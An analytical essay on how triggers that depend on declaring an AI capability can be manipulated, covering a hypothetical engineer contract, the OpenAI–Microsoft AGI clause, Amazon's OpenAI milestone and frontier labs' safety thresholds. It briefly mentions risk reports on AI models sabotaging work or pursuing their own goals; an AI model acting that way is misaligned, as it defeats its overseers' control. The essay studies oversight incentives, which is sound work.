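# Designing Capability Declaration Triggers That Resist Manipulation

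## What is a capability declaration trigger, and where can it be manipulated?

A capability declaration trigger is a condition in a contract, law or company policy that brings a payment or legal duty into force when someone with the authority to do so declares that an AI system has reached a stated capability. Insurers and disaster funds have used other kinds of trigger for much longer. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) describes a trigger as a pre-arranged set of conditions that determines when a financial or operational response begins. This is meant to settle a hard decision before it becomes urgent. AI adds a difficulty because people disagree about what a system can do even when they look at the same results.

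In a hypothetical agreement, the "engineer contract", an investor promises a developer $1 billion if the developer's AI system "can do the work of a skilled engineer". The contract does not define the phrase.

The developer would argue that the system "can" do the work if it has once built a program that would take an engineer a week, even if that took several failed attempts and a lot of computing time. The investor would point out that "the work" in most jobs includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility when it breaks. "Skilled" might mean an average professional or a very good one, and "engineer" doesn't have to mean a software engineer.

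Both of them could cite results from current models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the best model for software engineering to date. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, also ranked it first overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on software engineering benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields but still called it bad at software engineering.

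An investor would probably prefer to ask whether an employer would accept the output. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded them against the standard for a human employee. The two leading models met 65% of the items on the grading list, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard. The developer could still point to a task that Epoch had dropped, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. An employer would therefore already accept the output for some of the work, and the engineer contract doesn't specify how much of the work has to qualify.

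### The parts of a trigger

Most of the dispute comes from parts of the trigger that the drafters left out. A complete trigger has nine parts, and the right-hand column below gives invented terms for each one in the engineer contract.

| Part | What it settles | A possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | What has to happen in the world | The system can take over the job of a software engineer with five years' experience |
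| Measure | The quantity or description that stands for the event | The share of real work tasks that an employer accepts without changes |
| Data source | Where the results come from | 200 unpublished tasks from outside firms |
| Threshold | The value that the system must reach | 90% of the tasks |
| Observation period | When, and for how long, the result must hold | Two rounds of tests three months apart, before the end of 2028 |
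| Party that reports | Who runs the test and supplies the result | A laboratory that neither side owns |
| Party that decides | Who makes the declaration | A panel of three engineers |
| Consequence | What follows, and how soon | $1 billion within 30 days |
| Appeal | How the losing side can contest the declaration | One retest, at the challenger's cost |

Public health authorities define events in ways that leave little room for dispute. According to Madhav and colleagues, a single laboratory-confirmed case is enough for an Ebola outbreak, and the outbreak is typically over after 42 days without a new linked case. An event definition also has to specify what counts as one event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers and policyholders litigated over whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center were one attack or two, with large sums depending on the answer. The same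 problem would arise in an AI contract covering a model that its developer updates every few weeks. If the March version passes half the test and the May version passes the other half, the contract would need to specify whether that counts as one system passing.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows how much of a trigger can be hidden from the public. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion later. According to filings reviewed by GeekWire, a technology news site, Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if OpenAI holds an initial public offering or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon has five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The commitment expires on December 31, 2028, damages cannot exceed the unfunded amount, and either company may ask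 a court to make the other perform. The filings disclose the consequence, deadline and remedies, but the companies redacted the milestone, so outsiders can't tell what the measure is or who decides whether it has been met.

According to the filings, the $35 billion commitment also ends if a separate collaboration agreement ends. A party that wanted to avoid paying might find it easier to end that agreement than to manipulate the milestone, depending on the agreement's terms, which are also not public.

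### Three families of trigger

Some triggers depend on a measured quantity. Catastrophe bonds pass the risk of a disaster from an insurer to investors, and *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) explains that the quantity can be the magnitude of an earthquake or the wind speed of a storm. With these parametric triggers, the money usually arrives within days or weeks, according to Madhav and colleagues, because nobody has to inspect the damage. The tradeoff for this speed is basis risk, the chance that the measured quantity doesn't match the event.

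Indemnity triggers depend on a proven loss. The insured party shows what the disaster cost, an assessor checks the claim, and the money arrives months or years later. Despite the wait, indemnity triggers remain the most common type in the catastrophe bond market. A capability in itself causes no loss, so the nearest equivalent for the engineer contract would be a proven economic result, such as audited savings on engineers' salaries.

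The remaining type of trigger depends on an authority's judgment. For example, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern, and some funds and insurance policies release money based on that declaration. Madhav and colleagues call such triggers qualitative and are wary of them because they involve expert opinion and political considerations, which modelers find hard to assign probabilities to.

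Some triggers combine conditions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of how insurers might cover AI, lists one structure that would require both an official certification and a minimum total of insured losses. It also reports that no catastrophe bonds for AI have formed because the market has no accepted parametric trigger. An outage at an AI provider or the withdrawal of a faulty model may not track insurers' losses.

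The leading developers use judgment-based triggers for capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three areas of dangerous capability that the company tracks, including AI self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Four months later, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it found that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the threshold but its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Tests informed both findings, but OpenAI made the determination under thresholds it had written itself.

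The engineer contract also belongs to this family by default. It has no measure and requires no proof of economic results, so someone will have to judge, probably a court, since the parties named no one. When no one is named, it can also be unclear what counts as a declaration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a payment had depended on AGI and no one had been named to declare it, lawyers could have spent a long time arguing over whether Brockman's remark to journalists was a declaration.

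### Who wants the declaration, and when

In the engineer contract, the developer wants an early declaration and the investor wants a late one, or none. Safety policies reverse the developer's incentive, because a finding of high capability brings heavier safeguards, which take time and money. Anthropic, assessing its model Mythos 5.1 under its own safety policy, judged it "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers, and rated the risk from automated AI research as low. That may well be right, and Epoch's office tasks support the same conclusion. Still, if Anthropic were the developer in the engineer contract, it would have a large financial incentive to describe the same model as more capable.

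The direction can also change within one deal. Amazon may buy its remaining OpenAI shares at any time, so the forced purchase matters only when Amazon would rather not buy. While Amazon wants the shares, neither company has much reason to fight over the milestone. If Amazon became reluctant to buy in late 2028, a declaration on December 30 would be worth up to $35 billion more to OpenAI than one on January 2.

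People outside the contract can also have a stake in the outcome. A company gains if a regulator declares a competitor's model too dangerous to release, and an employee with shares in the developer gains from whatever brings in the $1 billion.

### Four points of attack

An interested party who wants to move a declaration can change the thing measured, change the measurement, influence the decision or rewrite the definition.

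One way to manipulate a trigger is to change the thing it measures, so that the event itself becomes more or less likely. Madhav and colleagues consider a government that relaxes disease control as the case count nears the level at which its insurance pays. They think it more plausible that the government would take half-hearted measures, knowing that the insurance will probably pay if they fail. This incentive for a protected party to let the bad event happen is called moral hazard. An AI developer has more control over its model than any government has over an epidemic. A developer that wants the declaration can train its model on tasks like those in the test. Hong and colleagues compare models trained for a benchmark to a high school student whose teachers drill for the SAT. A developer that wants to avoid the declaration can postpone a training run or leave one skill undeveloped.

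Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A coding test that tracked engineering skill when nothing depended on the score will track that skill less well once $1 billion depends on the score, because the developer can then profit from raising the score without improving the skill.

A trigger can be manipulated by falsifying the measurement it depends on, without changing the thing being measured. Two Colorado farmers had federal insurance that pays when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and others made rain gauges record less rain than fell by covering them with farm equipment, filling them with silicone, cutting their wires and tipping over the buckets that collected the water, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). The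 farmers pleaded guilty, agreed to pay more than $6.5 million in all and received prison terms of two and six months.

An AI model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Allowing fewer attempts or less computing time will lower the score without any change to the model, and a developer that runs its own tests decides how much of each to allow.

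The decision can be influenced wherever a person or committee makes it. Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may become more or less ready to declare an emergency once a payout depends on it, and that the problem is worse when the agency that declares also receives the money. A developer that judges its own model is in a similar position, except that declaring brings a burden instead of a payout. When OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, gave the company credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". The declaration is some evidence of good faith, since it was inconvenient for the company. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would handle a close case, where it could talk itself into either answer.

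Finally, a party can try to shape the definition in its favor. Madhav and colleagues write that beneficiaries of disaster funds want the money early and on few conditions, while those who put up the capital may insist on indisputable confirmation of the event. With AGI, the wording of the definition can determine whether a model qualifies. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) chose a definition that covers only intellectual tasks at a computer, with most human experts as the standard, and concluded that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. Mollick adds that computer work is just one part of most jobs, so the same model would be much further from meeting a definition based on whole jobs. Parties can also drop the definition. Microsoft's older deal with OpenAI had an AGI clause, but OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, quoted by GeekWire, said of the Amazon agreement, "We're not doing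 new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

### Manipulation, honest error and one-sided drafting

Manipulation requires an interested party who acts to move the declaration away from what a fair application of the agreed terms would give. A wrong or unwelcome declaration doesn't prove manipulation, because honest error can produce the same record. In one of Epoch's office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A tester who chose the same setting to keep a model under a threshold would be manipulating the measurement. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need the reasons for the setting, which is an argument for making testers write them down beforehand.

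In one-sided drafting, everyone follows the terms, but the terms favor one party. If the investor in the engineer contract had insisted on a threshold of 100% and the developer had signed, the developer would have made a bad deal but would have no grounds to complain of manipulation. Bargaining over a definition becomes an attack when one side hides what it knows, for instance if the developer proposes a test that its own unreleased model has already passed. It is also an attack when a party with power over the wording changes it after signing.

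Some cases fit none of these descriptions. Madhav and colleagues imagine an insurance policy that pays when the Nipah virus has killed 20 people. Nineteen patients die within three weeks. The twentieth dies a week later, after the outbreak has ended, and the policy pays. The investors see the money as going to an emergency that is over, while the government sees it as repayment for the work that ended it. The same paper describes a harder case, in which the prospect of a payout leads a country to look for infections more thoroughly. It finds more of them, all real, so the insurer pays more often than it had priced for. Similarly, a developer might spend heavily on elicitation to reach the engineer contract's threshold. The capability it uncovers would be real, and whether the investor has a grievance would depend on whether the contract limited the effort.

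## What happened to contracts that turned on artificial general intelligence?

The best-known contract of this kind was OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft, under which some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements and press reports from 2019 to April 2026. The companies changed the definition of AGI, then the procedure for declaring it, and finally removed the clause.

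### A license for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019, OpenAI planned to raise money for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It could also have raised money by building a product, but it thought this would change its focus.

This put a ceiling on the license, but OpenAI had no precise way to tell when a system had passed it. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", without specifying whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. A system might do 60% of the tasks in an economy while those tasks account for only 30% of wages. Willison complains that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

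OpenAI could probably declare on its own that it had reached artificial general intelligence. The earlier contracts aren't public, but when the companies added an expert panel in 2025, OpenAI wrote that its declaration "will now be verified", which suggests that no one had to verify it before. If so, OpenAI could choose when to recover its most valuable technology, under a definition loose enough to support an early claim. Microsoft would have lost access just as the technology it had paid for became most useful. The columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, joked in 2023 about an OpenAI that builds a superintelligence, pays its investors the limited return they had agreed to and no longer needs them.

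### A definition in dollars

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. According to Willison's account of the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could earn enough profit to pay its earliest investors, including Microsoft, the maximum return they had been promised. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

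The condition protected Microsoft well because OpenAI could no longer end the license just by pointing to an impressive model. The model also had to be able to earn the early investors their full return, which made the condition work more like the repayment of a debt than a test of capability.

A profit condition also had a practical advantage, because auditors check companies' profits every year under rules that both sides know, whereas researchers still disagree about how to test for AGI. Like the indemnity triggers in the previous section, a profit condition requires someone to prove an economic result.

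The reported wording refers to the "ability to generate" profits. If that means profits already earned, an auditor can check whether the condition was met. If it means profits that a system could earn, someone has to forecast them, and OpenAI could have argued that the condition was met on the day the system first worked, while Microsoft would have wanted evidence of profits actually earned.

Even on the stricter reading, profit is a poor measure of capability. A chatbot with a billion users and a good advertising business might earn $100 billion and set off the trigger while falling far short of the charter's definition. A system that did outperform people at most work might earn too little to set it off if three competitors had similar systems and undercut one another's prices.

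Accounting choices can also move the date. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year before the cost of its data centers and spends $30 billion a year on new ones. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect it to last. If they assume six years, total profits pass $100 billion about five months into the third year. If they assume three, total profits pass it halfway through the fourth. The six-year assumption brings the declaration forward by about 13 months, even though the computers and the AI are the same in both cases.

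Prices have a similar effect. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models on July 30, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. If the profit definition had still been in force, a cut that reduced profits would also have postponed the point at which AGI counted as achieved. Because companies routinely cut prices to win customers, it would have been hard to show that the developer intended the delay.

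The profit definition's main defect was that it measured the success of a business, but it was probably harder to manipulate than the charter's definition. A developer that raises its prices to reach the threshold early will lose customers, so this kind of manipulation costs money. Small adjustments to the accounts matter only when the total is already close to $100 billion.

### The expert panel

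On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose from a declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI.

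Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced its incentive to oppose a declaration, but the incentive was still strong. For every dollar of shared revenue that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would recover about 27 cents through its stake, leaving a net loss of about 73 cents before taxes.

The panel made a premature declaration harder, but OpenAI kept control of the timing because the panel's announced role began only after OpenAI had declared. The announcement also didn't specify who would choose the experts, what standard of proof they would apply or how long they could take. Choosing the panel is a separate problem, since an interested party may be able to get the decision it wants by influencing the appointments.

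The announcement was also imprecise about when rights would change. Revenue sharing would last until the panel "verifies AGI", while Microsoft's exclusive rights would last "until" AGI, with no mention of the panel. A third term limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology "prior to AGI being declared". If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had verified it in September, the companies could have disagreed about which rights applied in between. The contract may have been more precise.

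On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The statement would have reassured Microsoft's shareholders, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the $100 billion definition was still in the contract. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so each new partnership could make the end of revenue sharing worth more to OpenAI.

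### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The amendment set a date and a maximum amount in place of a condition that someone would have had to judge.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
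| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models | Microsoft's cloud only, for API access, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Microsoft's |

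Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer had to fear that a declaration would end the payments early. OpenAI could no longer end them that way, but the cap now limited what it would owe. OpenAI also gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models in return for the freedom to sell through other clouds, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) explains. The companies can still argue about which revenue counts toward the payments, but they can settle that ordinary commercial dispute without deciding how intelligent a model is.

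OpenAI did not publicly declare AGI in the six months between the two agreements, so the panel never had to decide a public case. Its record is therefore not evidence for or against expert panels.

### A declaration with no contract behind it

On September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the amendment, Greg Brockman made the claim that would have started the panel's work. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and told them he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

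When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), which quotes this exchange from The New Stack, concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same month that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. A panel would have needed all three to verify Brockman's claim.

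People may declare a capability more freely once nothing depends on it. Brockman's answer gives this some support, since he brought up the missing contractual trigger himself when asked about a formal declaration. The timing also fits, because OpenAI made no declaration while the clause was in force and its president made an informal one soon after it ended.

OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration while the clause was in force. If money were all that mattered, it should have been more eager to declare before April 2026 than after. It may have held back because it expected the panel to refuse, because it couldn't meet the profit definition, or because it didn't want a dispute with its largest cloud supplier. It may also have thought its models weren't good enough. GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to date and was released only after the clause was gone, so Brockman might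 have made the same remark about it under the old contract.

The statement by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is only a rough comparison. His claim was even plainer, though no one has reported that Nvidia had an AGI clause to escape, so such claims can appear without the removal of a clause. But he had other reasons to be enthusiastic, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use and had agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI. Isolating the clause's effect would require comparing what a company says about the same model with and without money at stake, and OpenAI's history doesn't allow that.

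A contract could define a declaration as a signed notice that names the model and cites the clause, which would avoid any argument over whether remarks like Brockman's count.

### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter setting out the terms of its $35 billion funding agreement with OpenAI, required OpenAI to notify Amazon in writing within two business days of the Mandatory Funding Event. A late notice would postpone Amazon's purchase by the length of the delay without canceling the obligation.

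OpenAI would therefore have both reported the event and received the money. The public parts of the letter name no independent body to check such a report, though the redacted parts may. Amazon could have contested a notice in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge would have decided without a jury. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The companies agreed to rule this out, which could have mattered a good deal because AGI is so hard to define.

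It remains uncertain whether the milestone was AGI. On February 25, 2026, two days before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and the terms were still under negotiation at the time. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*). The Financial Times also reported that the milestone was AGI, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Amazon's quarterly report, which Calcbench quotes, mentions only "OpenAI meeting specified milestones".

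GeekWire took Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that the milestone in the Amazon deal was something other than AGI. The remark supports that reading, but it could have been accurate even if the milestone was AGI. Microsoft's rights would have stopped at AGI, whereas an AGI milestone in the Amazon deal would have started a payment.

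Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". That timetable fits an expected IPO better than a scientific milestone of uncertain date, but this is weak evidence. Press reports make it plausible that the conditions include AGI, but nobody has published the text that would confirm it.

The payment is much better documented. Amazon disclosed in a July 31, 2026 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. PYMNTS, which reported the filing, cited The Information's observations that OpenAI hadn't gone public and that Amazon gave no reason for paying.

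According to an August 1 Financial Times report, relayed by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, OpenAI had neither gone public nor achieved the major AI breakthrough that was the other condition. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action because the Amazon partnership might breach its own agreement with OpenAI. This explanation depends on anonymous sources, but it fits the dates of the payments.

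It also fits the deal's terms, which let Amazon buy the shares at any time at a price fixed in February that works out to about $688 a share. The payment is therefore no evidence that OpenAI had achieved AGI or that Amazon believed it had. Amazon had already paid when Brockman spoke in September, so his remarks couldn't have affected the payment either.

### Whether to drop the trigger or repair it

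OpenAI gave predictability as a reason for the April amendment. A company preparing to go public has to tell investors how long it will owe part of its revenue to a partner. Under the October agreement, that depended on when OpenAI would declare AGI and whether a panel would agree. Under the amendment, the payments end after 2030, or sooner if they reach the cap, and neither company can bring the 2030 date forward by changing a test or a definition.

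A trigger this large also strains the partnership. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and owned about a quarter of the company, but it had a financial reason to deny that OpenAI had achieved its stated aim. Even an honest declaration could have led to a long dispute between two companies that needed to keep working together.

The argument for repair is that a date can't preserve the limit in the 2019 license, which covered only technology short of AGI. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that does most of the economy's work, Microsoft will hold a license to it through 2032, just as it would for a minor upgrade. Anyone who thought the most powerful systems should stay outside a commercial license has lost that protection, though much of it was already gone in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI.

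The companies could have repaired the clause by replacing AGI with a narrower capability that outside testers can measure. They could also have reduced the revenue share in steps, so that the outcome didn't depend on a single finding. Such a clause would still have needed tests that both sides trusted, and it would have left OpenAI's future costs less certain than a date and a cap do.

For the revenue share, dropping the trigger was probably better than repairing it, because the two companies could divide the money without agreeing on what AGI is. Repair is easier to justify when the capability is the reason for the duty. If a developer must add safeguards once its model can break into well-protected computer systems, a fixed date would impose them too early on a weak model or too late on a strong one.

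## What happens when declaring a capability costs the developer?

Under an AI developer's safety policy, the company that has to pay for the safeguards usually also runs the tests, so it can save money by declaring a capability late or by defining it so that its models don't qualify.

### How the company thresholds work

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, took effect on July 8. It has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and for automated research.

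Anthropic considers the research threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

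Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a developer's use of computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined increase is ninefold. Doubling that rate gives an increase of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

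OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a lower bar for "High" self-improvement. A model meets it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) adds an alert threshold below each critical level to give the company time to prepare a response.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
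|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Its own experts, usually with outside feedback | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with some outside testers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Security projects, monitoring of internal AI development and published risk reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at the higher "Critical" level | A response plan and a review of the safety case before release |
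| Who can change the rule | The board, on a proposal from the two people who decide | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

None of the three companies lets an outsider make the finding. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report if it concludes that its models have crossed the research threshold and has removed important information from the report's public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the company's board, can request a review at other times. But the automatic review depends on Anthropic's own declaration, which gives the company one more reason to delay declaring.

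### Safeguards for a threshold that no one can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with "ASL-3" protections, which include tighter security and filters against misuse for weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

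Under the version of the policy in force at the time, Anthropic could keep the lighter safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof, because the developer has to rule out the capability to avoid stronger safeguards. If the experts see a 20% chance after all the tests that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer has to apply the stronger safeguards, whereas a rule that required proof of the capability would let it do nothing.

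Reversing the burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from poor testing. An inconclusive test saves the developer money when someone has to prove the capability, but costs it money when it has to rule the capability out, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. The developer still has an incentive to test gently, because a model that performs badly for lack of elicitation can look well below the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and judged it unlikely that this had made the results substantially too low.

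Reversing the burden of proof leads to false positives, which can last a long time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) reports that more than nine months after May 2025, and after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but couldn't make a good case that it was low. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led its 2026 rewrite of the policy, calls this the "grey zone" and expects the company to spend a long time in it.

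Both companies could be cautious in 2025 because filters and better security let them keep selling their models. Caution was harder at Anthropic's next threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to produce a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which addressed some of the same issues without declaring the threshold crossed. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer contained that threshold.

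### The end of the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause. Williams and Freund point out that the commitment always allowed exceptions. The first version allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed them whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

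Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It kept its existing safeguards and moved the more demanding ones, such as security against theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Karnofsky gives another reason, more closely related to how triggers work. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without something close to a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He had a rewrite to defend, but his account is fairly credible because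 few companies would choose to publicize this kind of pressure on their own risk assessments.

Williams and Freund accept much of this but still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was real. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway won't get the same reaction. Karnofsky answers that a pause in the grey zone would look like a false alarm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change mainly as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

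I think the rewrite probably made honest declarations more likely and less useful.

A developer that no longer has to stop its business when it crosses a threshold has less reason to deny crossing it, but the declaration also protects the public less.

Some duty to delay remains. If Anthropic has a model that meets the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic judges both conditions itself. A company under pressure could therefore admit the capability and avoid the delay by concluding that a competitor is close behind.

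### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has redefined its research threshold several times. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, Anthropic excluded a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace doesn't look like that.

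The reason is fair, but the timing was awkward. The revision made the threshold harder to meet and took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the model assessments in Anthropic's next risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the private version of that report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

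The public version of the report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, which was the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Because the result was only 1.5% below it, almost any choice Anthropic made about the baseline could have changed the answer.

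On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told prospective shareholders in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the system card covers one model, while the determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

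Counting expectations makes the trigger faster, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterward. But expectations are hard to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR listed forecasts among the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions.

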